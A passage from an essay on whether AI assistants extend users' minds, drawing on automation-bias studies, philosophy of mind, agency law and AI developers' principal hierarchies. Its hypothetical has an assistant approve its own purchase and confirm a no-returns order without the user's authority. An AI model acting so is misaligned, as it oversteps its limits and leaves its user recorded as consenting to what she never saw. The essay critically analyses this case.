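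The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. In one case, AMIE stated that a heart scan showed a particular abnormality, and the cardiologist had reason to think this was false because the scan report in the patient's file didn't mention it. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look again at the same ambiguous image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often than specialists do.

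The people who gain most from an assistant's advice may also be the least able to reject it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. A specialist can epistemically integrate such a tool but has little use for it, at least for diagnosis.

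### Do explanations help?

An assistant could give Faiza reasons for its answer, which would give her more to check against what she knows. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with people in roughly her position. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems.

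Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. The table gives the results, with the figures for wrong answers calculated from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.

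| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | about 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | about 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 47% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did hardly better than chance, which supports Naeem and Hauser's concession about Faiza. Explanations helped a little at best. An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Only seeing arguments both for and against it clearly made them less willing to accept wrong answers.

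Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results for the full reasoning don't fit that conclusion well. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. However, with about 200 judgments in each group, even the largest difference in accuracy, between 53.8% and 60.4%, could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that no kind of explanation made non-experts good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

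The most helpful kind of explanation also seemed to depend on what people knew. The model's reasoning or its summary helped most when participants thought they might be able to solve a problem, and the arguments on both sides helped most when they thought they couldn't. This makes sense if people with some knowledge can find a faulty step themselves, while people without it need someone to point out where the fault might be.

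Reading arguments for and against an answer is also a form of scrutiny, so someone who did this every time would not be endorsing the assistant's output automatically. On Clark's version of the conditions, the format that best helps Faiza therefore also prevents the assistant from counting as part of her mind.

### Does expertise survive the reliance?

If experts notice an assistant's errors because of their own knowledge and skills, it matters whether they keep them once they rely on the assistant. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. In a short 2026 review, *Is AI making us stupid?*,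 Cash, Kelly and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that having the tool may have weakened the doctors' skills.

Margondai and colleagues summarise strong objections to the study. The patients seen before and after the tool was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for growths. Only 19 endoscopists took part. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, though both should have if the doctors had become worse at looking. According to Cash and colleagues, the tool was available for a random selection of cases after it was introduced, but this doesn't fix the before-and-after comparison, which involved different patients at different times.

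Six percentage points would be a large loss in a few months, and differences between the patients could explain at least part of it. The study is a good reason to run a better one, but it is weak evidence that using an AI tool for a few months makes doctors worse.

There is stronger evidence that relying on AI can keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students who could get answers from an AI tool did better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. A third group, who used an AI tutor designed to probe their understanding without giving them the answers, did no worse on the test than students who had practised without AI. Cash and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how people use AI. They also expect any losses to be mostly in the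 skills people hand over to it, because basic abilities such as working memory are hard to improve or impair.

That is less reassuring than it sounds for someone who hopes to notice an assistant's failures, because spotting a false claim about the deep sea takes some knowledge of the deep sea as well as working memory. In another experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, people who researched a topic with an AI system learned less about it than people who used Google. So someone who asks an assistant about everything may end up with less of the rough general knowledge that Naeem and Hauser want her to use as a defence.

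Aviation suggests a similar problem. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation kept most of their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. People need those skills when the automation goes wrong. By contrast, meta-analyses of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills. But calculators seldom fail, so the students had little need to practise noticing failures.

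### Making failures easier to notice

Naeem and Hauser's main design proposal is that AI should fail conspicuously. They would prefer an EarSpeak that shuts down at the first sign of trouble to one that keeps making its best guess. For an assistant, this would mean declining to answer when it doesn't have the answer, as some leading models now do far more often than others. Of the remedies, this one preserves extension best, because it interrupts the user only when the assistant fails. Its weakness is that the assistant has to detect its own failure, and a language model that misses its mistake produces the same fluent text as usual.

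Sometimes a user can notice the mistake anyway. Palod and colleagues mention a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model's explanations were inconsistent. Faiza could notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject, so it is one of the few undercutting defeaters she could use. She would lose it if the assistant were designed to smooth over contradictions to make answers easier to read.

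An assistant could also give a confidence level with each answer, as Naeem and Hauser suggest for EarSpeak. A user could then learn to accept confident answers without checking them and stop only at doubtful ones, much as she hesitates when her own memory is vague. The assistant would still count as part of her mind for the confident answers. This works only if the stated confidence is well calibrated and people use it well. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores from an older kind of AI system brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. A trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is testing a version for doctors, who see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.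 It was still recruiting its 50 participants in March 2026.

A general warning that an assistant makes errors is a less demanding safeguard. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students classified tissue samples from imaginary patients with help from an AI system, and only some were told how often it was right or wrong. The study found that warning people about errors made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias. Such a warning is an undercutting defeater for all of the assistant's answers, because it gives the user a reason to doubt them without showing that any is false. If it makes the user cautious, the assistant stops being part of their mind, just as Otto's notebook would stop being part of his if he began to suspect that someone was tampering with it. A narrower warning, for example that the assistant is poor at recent election rules, would have this effect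 only for that subject.

Designers can also make people stop before they accept an output. The supermarket device was an early, gentle version that slowed shoppers without blocking them. Permission requests in coding agents are stricter, but they can lose their effect with repetition. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused far fewer dangerous commands after they had clicked through 50 harmless requests. A pause interrupts automatic endorsement only while the user spends it thinking. Once she has learned to click through it, she accepts outputs automatically and the tool is transparent again.

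The remaining option is to check the assistant between uses. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark calls looking after one's tools for thinking "extended cognitive hygiene". Clark, Carter and Palermos had earlier written, in a chapter that Wheeler quotes, that tools which extend the mind should normally "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, deliberate attention, which helps explain why this care has to happen between uses. Periodic checks let a user accept individual answers automatically and still find out whether the assistant deserves that trust, much as people have their eyes tested without doubting what they see every day.

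A user could check how often her assistant is wrong by picking answers at random from the past month and looking them up, or by asking it things she already knows. If she checks 60 answers and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its answers to questions of that kind are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, she would have to check about 300 and find no mistakes. She would also have to start again whenever the provider changed the model.

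## Is the assistant a part of the mind, a support for it, or another party?

A user who checks 60 of her assistant's answers to count the errors could be testing her own memory, inspecting a tool or checking up on an adviser. She does the same thing in each case. Supporters and critics of the extended mind thesis mostly agree about what people do with notebooks and computers but disagree about how to describe it. Each side therefore has to show that its description explains more, or that the other's has consequences too odd to accept.

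### Causes and parts

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that the thesis confuses what affects a mind with what belongs to it. The heart and the lungs affect each other, but the lungs don't pump blood. Similarly, Otto and his notebook affect each other, but it doesn't follow that any thinking goes on in the notebook.

Clark agrees that a notebook doesn't think on its own, but points out that a single neuron doesn't either. Both can still contribute to a larger system that thinks. Adams and Aizawa therefore need a feature that parts of a mind have and notebooks lack, and they proposed two in 2001.

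One objection is that written words mean something only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts don't get their meaning from convention. Clark replies that when someone solves a problem by picturing a Venn diagram, the picture is part of their thinking, even though the overlap between its circles gets its meaning from convention.

The other feature is regularity. Human memory follows patterns, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and Adams and Aizawa doubt that any such patterns hold across photo albums, tattoos and Rolodexes. Clark answers that the processes inside the head may be just as varied, and that they are united by their role in guiding a creature that reasons and acts, a role the notebook shares.

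The objection about meaning is harder to apply to an assistant. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, compare a language model to an AI system that designs road signs. A stop sign has a meaning because people gave it one. If the system learned from traffic data and laid out signs for a new city, its signs would also have meanings, although nobody had decided what each one should mean. Otto meant what he wrote, but no person meant the sentences an assistant produces. Clark could reply that these sentences still lead to real thoughts when the user reads them. A newspaper's sentences do too, so the reply answers the objection without giving a reason to count the assistant as part of the user's mind.

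Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, suggest a way to make the dispute less abstract. Something is part of a mechanism only relative to what the mechanism explains. The blades and screw of scissors, for example, are parts of the mechanism that cuts rope. By this standard, when someone translates a contract with an assistant, the assistant is clearly part of the mechanism that produces the translation. Critics of the extended mind thesis can accept this, because it leaves open whether the whole mechanism is the translator's mind.

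### A support that isn't a part

In 2004, the philosopher Robert Rupert argued that embedded cognition explains as much as the extended mind thesis while claiming less. A psychologist explaining why Otto walks to 53rd Street has to mention his notebook but doesn't have to call it part of his mind. Rupert added that psychologists usually study a person who persists while her tools change, and that they would lose this lasting subject if the mind grew and shrank with each tool.

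The point about persistence is stronger for assistants than for notebooks. Suppose a user moves from ChatGPT to Claude. On the embedded view, she is the same thinker learning a new tool, which explains why she brings her old habits with her. On the extended view, she may have replaced part of her mind in an afternoon. This is possible, since people can lose part of their minds just as quickly through a stroke, but it makes an ordinary change of supplier seem comparable to an injury.

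Some defenders of the thesis reply that a tool needn't work like the brain to be part of the mind, because it may contribute something the brain can't. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) gives the example of actors who used props, plot diagrams and bodily positions to keep a great many roles in memory. Without these tools, their remembering would have been a different process. But embedded cognition also holds that people depend heavily on their tools, so the example doesn't favour either view.

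Scientific practice also gives the thesis little support. *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the researcher Brooke-Wilson as observing that very few people now model notebooks as extensions of their owners' minds. Researchers may have found notebooks uninteresting, and AI assistants could change that. But so far, the studies of how people accept, check and learn from an assistant's answers make just as much sense if the assistant is only a support.

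### How far the mind would spread

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook and his stored memories should be treated alike, but concludes that neither is strictly part of his mind. Gertler counts only occurrent states, meaning what Otto is thinking or feeling at the moment, and argues for this from what would follow if stored information counted too.

Suppose Otto programs a robot with the contents of his notebook, and the robot acts on them. If those contents are his beliefs, and beliefs can cause behaviour without passing through his conscious thoughts, the robot's movements seem to be Otto's own behaviour. Someone who holds that the contents are his beliefs could require behaviour to involve Otto's body, but then if the robot acted on the information by hitting his knee, the jerk of his leg would count as something he did.

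AI agents have made the first half of this story ordinary. A user tells her agent that she prefers aisle seats, and months later it books one while she is asleep. If the stored preference is her desire, then her desire has caused a booking without her thinking about it. She may well say "I booked a flight", but she would say the same if a travel agent had booked it, and nobody would conclude that the travel agent is part of her mind.

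Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin, Ingo, and that each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. They would then share the same belief, and neither would have special access to it. A couple who keep their household information in one assistant account are in a similar position. In reply to a similar worry, Clark says that special access is only a fact about how brains happen to work. If scientists could read someone's memories, the memories would still belong to that person. This shows that other people could have access to a belief, but it less clearly shows that one belief could belong equally to two people.

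Clark replies that views like Gertler's make the mind too small, because without long-term knowledge and memories a person would be little more than a set of processes for controlling current thoughts. Most people would agree, since they don't think they stop believing things when they fall asleep. But Gertler's cases show that the thesis is harder to accept once a store of information can act by itself and serve several people at once.

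### Shared and contested space

Kim Sterelny bases his worry about tampering on a difference between the body and its surroundings. The parts of a body evolved together and mostly cooperate, so signals between them need little checking. Outside the body, some animals survive by hiding or misleading others, so a cat may stop and look hard before crossing a lawn that seems safe.

Clark replies that how much people check a source is a good guide to how secure it needs to be. If Otto never worries about forged entries, there may be no one forging them. As he guards less against forgery, the notebook becomes more like a channel inside his head.

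This reasoning works less well for assistants. People's habits reflect the risks only if they have had a chance to learn from being deceived, and some influence is hard to discover. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine smart glasses that whisper the name of a wine just as the wearer hesitates over the list. She likes the wine and might have chosen it herself, but two others would have suited her equally well, and the glasses named this one because of a paid promotion. Nobody has told her anything false, so she may never become suspicious. Clark could still say that the glasses are part of her mind, since his condition depends on whether she trusts them. But he couldn't use her trust as evidence that nobody is influencing what the glasses suggest.

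### Answers as testimony

Philosophers say a belief comes from testimony when someone holds it because another person told her. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, argue that accepting a chatbot's answer without checking its reasoning is no different from accepting a confident doctor's diagnosis. They expect Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments would have given much the same results with a confident human adviser. They also argue that people can't surrender to themselves, so the phrase "cognitive surrender" implies that the AI is outside the user's mind.

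Clark's endorsement condition draws a similar line between tools and other people. An assistant resembles a speaker in that it composes sentences nobody has written before, gives reasons when a user objects, and adapts to the listener. The chatbot in Liu and colleagues' study, for example, gave reasons when a participant questioned its survival ranking. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, note that a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely and that users can set it to agree with them. A friend, by contrast, might get tired of hearing about the same problem repeatedly, or gently suggest another way of looking at it.

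The ability to compose new sentences is the least important of these differences, because people also construct much of what they remember, as Michaelian argues and Clark accepts. An assistant that rewords a user's notes therefore resembles Inga's memory more than Otto's notebook does.

The ability to argue matters more. Inga's memory can mislead her, but it can't reply when she doubts it. A source that can reply may persuade her to accept a mistake she had questioned, so she has to judge its reasons as she would another person's.

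Whether the parallel with Otto holds therefore depends on what the user asks. If she asks for her sister's address and the assistant finds it in her notes, the information is hers, even if the wording is new. If she then asks whether to lend her sister money, she is asking for advice. According to Cuffari and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Clowes draws a related distinction between "assistant" AI, which people relate to in the third person, "extension" AI, which they relate to in the first, and "companion" AI, which they relate to in the second. The same product could be all three in one conversation.

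Researchers disagree about whether an assistant is really a speaker. Cuffari and colleagues think that talking to one is closer to social interaction than to using a tool, but they deny that it is a full partner, because people have to maintain it and its standards come entirely from outside. Others give it a little more independence. Chalmers, in the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes what users talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character a user talks to emerges as user and model each form a picture of the other, so the user helps to create the other party.

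Chalmers also gave a talk titled "Do large language models extend the mind?" at the University of California, Riverside, in 2023. The abstract of his later Aarhus University lecture, *Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?*, lists whether and when they can as a topic, without committing to an answer. An assistant could be both a quasi-agent and an extension of the mind. Clark and Chalmers allowed in 1998 that a secretary, who is certainly another party, might hold some of a person's beliefs.

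A high rate of automatic acceptance doesn't show whether an assistant's output is testimony or memory, because we would expect it in either case. People often believe what others tell them, and the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that they may do so unless they have a reason to doubt it.

### Midtended cognition

Some philosophers think AI needs a new category. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe someone at a conference who is trying to say what is wrong with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker, who already held the opinion, adopts the word as their own and finishes the sentence with it.

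They call the AI version of this "midtended" cognition, because it lies between what a person intends from within and what she does with outside tools. They define it as cases where a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of a person's intentional work on something she is producing, such as a text, while she keeps some sense of agency or authorship.

Midtention depends on how finely the user's and the system's contributions interlock, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call depth. They class asking ChatGPT for a paragraph and getting one as conversation. If the system completes the user's sentences word by word as she types, and she accepts or changes each suggestion, the process is midtended. A second dimension, width, is how much context the system uses, from the last word typed to everything she has ever read or written. A wide system can offer words that sound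 like hers, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result is her own.

This explains why two emails with identical wording can involve very different amounts of the sender's own thinking. It also adds to the doubts about phenomenal transparency. In the paper's example, a smart tennis racket adjusts a player's strokes without interrupting her sense of flow. She may feel in complete control because the adjustments are too small for her to notice.

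But the definition relies on a sense of authorship, which can be ambiguous. In a 2024 study by Draxler and colleagues that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite, people didn't feel that they owned text an AI had generated, but still declared themselves its authors. It is unclear whether their writing was midtended. The category also doesn't determine where a mind ends, since the colleague who suggests "abstruse" contributes to the speaker's sentence in the same way and remains a separate person.

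### System 0

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI now forms a "System 0", which selects and arranges information before either kind of thinking begins. Google's AI Overviews, for example, pick out what is relevant before a reader starts to think about her search results.

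The System 0 proposal has moved closer to the extended mind thesis. The 2024 abstract says that System 0 shapes the inputs to human thinking "rather than simply extending them", which makes it sound like a support. *System 0* (Chiriatti, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a cognitive extension, and the 2026 paper treats it as a constitutive part of the mind when a person's use of it is integrated enough.

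Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues worry about what they call cognitive colonization, in which part of a person's mind serves goals that someone else has set, such as keeping her engaged, and she can't see that it does. Gertler argues against the extended mind thesis with a similar case, in which Elsa hands control of her thoughts to a demon that she mistakes for a virtuous creature. The arrangement meets all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Yet if Elsa later wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the right answer seems to be yes. That answer is difficult to give if we call the demon part of her mind, and the same problem arises if we call a colonizing AI part of its user's mind.

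The evidence for System 0 is also hard to interpret. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite one study in which habitual GPS users became disoriented without it, and another in which people who had worked with a biased AI on simulated diagnoses kept making its errors after it was gone. They take both results as signs of integration, but the results support different conclusions. If GPS is part of someone's mind, she should lose an ability when she loses the device, as Otto would lose the address with his notebook. A bias that remains after the AI is gone is in the person's own head, like a mistake a student learned from a bad textbook. If an effect counts as evidence of integration whether it ends or persists when the tool is removed, it is hard to see what result would count against integration.

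The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger suggests in the Communications of the ACM article that whether something is part of human cognition may be determined by what happens when it is removed. That test would measure how much a person depends on it, but people also depend on supports, such as glasses.

### Grading integration

Some researchers prefer to measure how closely a person and a tool fit together rather than give a yes-or-no answer. The philosopher Richard Heersmink proposed eight dimensions for this in 2015. The table gives a rough assessment of Otto's notebook and an assistant with memory.

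| Dimension | Otto's notebook | AI assistant with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow in both directions | He writes and reads | Each reply responds to the user, and the system updates its memory |
| Reliable access | High | High, apart from outages and usage limits |
| Durability of the relationship | Years | Possibly years, but the model changes |
| Trust | Nearly complete | Varies by task |
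| Ease of use | High | High |
| Ease of understanding the information | High | High for the words, often low for their source |
| Fit to the individual | He does all the tailoring | The provider's system does much of it |
| Change in the person's own abilities | Probably small | Uncertain |

Neither is clearly more integrated overall, and the dimensions have no agreed weights. The scores can also hide important differences. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that a tool's close fit to its user used to mean that the user had shaped it. An assistant may fit its user just as well because a company has shaped it, partly for the company's own purposes.

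Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, proposes combining these dimensions with an experimental test called mutual manipulability. Researchers would change the assistant's memory, context or training and see whether the person reasons differently. They would also change the person's goals or prompts and see whether the assistant's output changes. If both happen, and integration is high on several dimensions, the pair would count as an extended cognitive system. Biempica has not yet reported any results from the test.

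The first part is too easy to pass. When a person gives a friend different information, the friend gives different advice, which changes what the person thinks. Any good conversation would pass, so it doesn't distinguish a part of the mind from another party. Otto's notebook might do worse, since a change in his goals makes him turn to a different page but doesn't change what is written there.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) reaches a similar result with a five-level scale. It puts notebooks at level 0, as mere storage, and personal AI assistants at level 2, where person and system adapt to each other and the system becomes a component of the person's thinking. On this scale, the assistant counts as part of the mind and Otto's notebook doesn't. Margondai and colleagues reach the opposite verdict because they apply Clark's endorsement condition, which favours a source a person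 can trust without checking. The scale favours a source that responds to its user, whereas Otto trusts his notebook partly because it doesn't respond to him.

### What depends on the description

Suppose an assistant gives a user the wrong deadline for registering to vote, and she misses it. If the assistant is part of her mind for questions like this, the mistake may be her own false belief. If it is a support, she used a faulty tool, and if it is another party, it misinformed her. None of these descriptions affects how often the assistant is wrong, how long the answer would have taken to check, or whether a warning would have helped. Researchers also don't need to choose among them to find out whether users are losing skills or whether advertisers are influencing the assistant's answers.

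Other questions seem to depend on which description is right, but they have practical answers that don't require choosing one. If a student can answer a question only with her assistant, an examiner might wonder whether she knows the answer. Schools faced a similar question about calculators and could settle it by deciding which skills they wanted to test. Deleting an assistant's memory might damage its user's mind or only her property, but a law could protect the memory in either case because she depends on it so much. Similarly, people can think that taking someone's wheelchair is worse than ordinary theft without believing that it is part of her body.

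The description matters most when someone has to decide whether the user and the assistant count as one party or two. If the assistant is another party, the user can give it instructions and compare its work with what she asked for. If it is a tool, she can inspect it by standards she holds independently of it. If it is part of her mind, it may already have helped form both her instructions and her standards.

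## If the assistant is part of the user, who is the principal?

A user who gives her assistant an instruction seems to be addressing something other than herself. Lawyers and economists assume this separation when they define an agent. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, defines agency in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) as a relationship between two persons in which the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave a similar definition in 1976, in which a principal engages another person to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. They were interested in what the principal spends on monitoring the agent and what she still loses because their interests differ.

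On either definition, a part of a person can't be that person's agent. Someone who picks up a cup hasn't engaged her hand to do it, and her hand can't exceed its authority or resign. So if an assistant is part of its user's mind, the user isn't its principal, just as Inga isn't the principal of her memory. Clark and Chalmers come close to accepting this at the end of their article by suggesting that some social activity may be less like communication and more like thought, in which case telling an assistant to book a table would be a way of deciding to book one.

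But on their view, a person's secretary, accountant or collaborator might hold some of her beliefs. Each of these is a separate person, and often her agent in the legal sense. If they are right, the line between parts and agents can't be as sharp as the definitions imply.

The two ideas are compatible if we specify what counts as part of the user. Suppose a barrister never learns her own appointments because her secretary remembers them. The secretary's memories of them might count as her beliefs without the secretary himself being part of her. He serves as her memory when he tells her that she is in court at ten, and as her agent when he rings the court to move the hearing. American agency law can similarly attribute an agent's knowledge to the principal while treating them as two people. If an agent knows a fact that matters to his job, the law generally treats the principal as knowing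 it too, even if he never told her, unless he was working against her.

An assistant could likewise be part of its user's memory but a separate agent when it acts for her. The difficult cases are tasks in which it remembers, decides and acts in one continuous process.

### One purchase, three descriptions

Mina runs a small design studio and has told her assistant to keep the office running within a monthly budget. When the printer breaks, the assistant drafts a purchase request for a $420 replacement. The studio's expenses software requires Mina's approval, and the assistant, logged in as Mina, approves it. At checkout, the shop warns that it doesn't accept returns on this model and asks the account holder to confirm the order. The assistant clicks "confirm". Mina finds out about the order when the printer arrives, and it doesn't take the large paper she uses.

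The technology for this is ordinary. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that an agent in a web browser acts as its user, using the same links, buttons and form fields she would. The table gives three ways to describe what happened.

| Step | The assistant is an organ of Mina's | Mina and the assistant are one principal | The assistant is an agent with several principals |
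|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the request | Mina considers buying the printer | The pair considers it | The agent makes Mina a proposal |
| Approving it in the expenses software | Mina approves | The pair approves | The agent approves its own proposal, which it may do only with authority from Mina |
| Answering the shop's prompt | Mina confirms | The pair confirms | The agent reports a confirmation that Mina hasn't given |

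### The assistant as an organ

Calling the assistant an organ works well when the user has already decided. If Mina had picked the printer and told the assistant to order it, the assistant's three clicks would be much like a browser filling in her address. She would be the buyer, and nobody would need to ask about authority.

In the example, though, Mina never considered this printer and wouldn't have wanted it. People distinguish what they do from what merely happens in their bodies. A driver whose leg twitches onto the accelerator hasn't decided to speed up, and the assistant's click looks more like that twitch than like a decision. A defender could answer that the click came from Mina's standing wishes to keep the office running and stay within budget, just as someone who buys her usual coffee without thinking still buys it on purpose. That answer works well for the ink cartridges Mina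 orders every month but poorly for the printer, because nothing she had told the assistant settled which model to buy.

Describing the assistant as an organ also prevents Mina from complaining that it lacked permission to buy the printer. She could make that complaint about a human office manager, but not about her own hand. She could only say that she had made a mistake.

### The user and the assistant as one principal

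Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself, not just his memory, is best regarded as an extended system made up of a biological organism and outside resources. By the same reasoning, Mina is a system made up of a human being and an assistant, and the studio's accounts belong to that system.

A rule might require the principal to approve every purchase. If the assistant is part of the user, the principal is the pair of human and assistant. A person can approve something with just a nod, so the pair approves as soon as a suitable part of it does. The assistant can therefore approve the purchase and answer the shop's confirmation prompt by itself. Mina will be recorded as having approved the purchase and confirmed it a few seconds later, although the human being saw neither screen.

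If the assistant were only an organ, Mina could still object that the click went against what she wanted. But if it is part of the principal, its output is part of what the principal wants, and her objection shows only that one half of the pair disagrees with the other. Giving the human half a veto would be sensible, but that would divide authority between two parties, when the description was meant to treat them as one.

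*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from Hernández-Orallo and Vold that helps to locate the mistake. An agent A with an extender E can form an extended agent, A[E], in which E is a part of A. Two agents who act together form a collective agent, A+E. Extenders lack autonomy, so an assistant that picks a printer and buys it unprompted isn't an extender. Mina and her assistant are closer to A+E, a collective in which one member's approval isn't automatically the other's.

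The mistake could cost Mina money. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed what they did. The act also lets a customer who makes an error while ordering from an automated shop cancel the order in some circumstances, if the shop gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen counts as such a chance, so Mina formally had one, even though only her assistant saw the screen.

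The safest remedy is to write approval rules about human beings instead of principals. If a rule requires that a person has read the order, the assistant can't meet it by clicking, even if the assistant counts as part of Mina's mind. An assistant's click is no evidence that a person was paying attention, and even a human click is weak evidence, as the coding testers who approved dangerous commands showed.

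### Whose instructions come first

The companies that make assistants describe them as serving several parties. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The three principals are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but the ranking isn't strict. Claude should refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, and operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

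Anthropic explains the ranking by comparing it to employment. Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer, within limits that Anthropic sets. By default, it should treat a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public who is using the operator's service. The user is therefore closer to a customer than to an employer. Someone who builds her own assistant on Claude is both operator and user, so a person's authority over the assistant depends partly on how she obtained it.

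OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command." In the December 2025 version, root rules come first, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. System-level rules, also from OpenAI, come next, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. Guidelines, which are defaults that users can change, come last. Text that reaches the model from web pages or other software has no authority by default.

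In the printer example, this arrangement gives the assistant a reason to stop. The shop isn't one of its principals, so the text on the confirmation screen is information, not an order. The purchase needs the account holder's confirmation, which the assistant can give only if Mina has authorised it to confirm purchases of this kind. Anthropic's constitution includes a similar rule for teams of AI agents. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself, and should check it against other information when the action is harmful or hard to undo.

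The drawback is more interruptions, which people learn to click through. Mina could reduce them by authorizing the assistant in advance to buy supplies under $50, say, and keeping all other decisions for herself. Firms have long set similar spending limits for their employees, and such a limit makes sense only if the spender and the person who sets it are different parties.

Lawyers would hesitate to call the assistant an agent, however. According to the commentary in the *Restatement*, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and is instead an instrument of the people who use it. So the developers' documents use "principal" to mean someone whose instructions count, without the legal duties that normally come with the term. A human agent who acts for two parties to the same deal has to tell each of them about the other and about anything else that would reasonably affect their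 judgment. If an operator had told Mina's assistant to favour one brand of printer, she would want someone to owe her that duty.

### Can something with prior duties to its maker be part of its user?

An assistant that puts its maker's rules above its user's wishes seems a poor candidate for part of the user's mind. Its maker could have it withhold the museum's address, but no company has that control over Inga's memory.

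Rules that come from someone else can't be enough to disqualify an assistant from being part of its user's mind. Many people have inhibitions their parents instilled in them, partly for the parents' convenience, and a doctor's training may leave her unable to take certain shortcuts seriously. These are parts of their minds even though other people put them there. The rules a developer trains into a model are like an upbringing in this way, and a user who knows about them can allow for them.

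However, a mother can't change her grown daughter's inhibitions overnight, whereas a developer or operator can give an assistant new instructions at any time, and its user may never see them. This continuing power to redirect the assistant is a stronger reason to count it as a separate party than its original rules are.

How much an assistant's prior duties matter depends on the task. When Mina asks for an address from her own notes, the developer and the operator presumably have no instructions that affect the answer. When she wants a printer, the operator might earn a commission on one model. Similarly, the barrister's secretary may have a contract with her chambers and duties to other barristers there, but he can still keep her appointments in his head. Those duties would matter a great deal if she asked him which chambers to join. An assistant with prior duties can therefore still be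 part of a user's memory, but those duties count heavily against treating its choices as the user's own.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. In a dispute that began in 2025, Amazon and Perplexity have argued in court over whether the assistant's visits to Amazon's website are the user's own.

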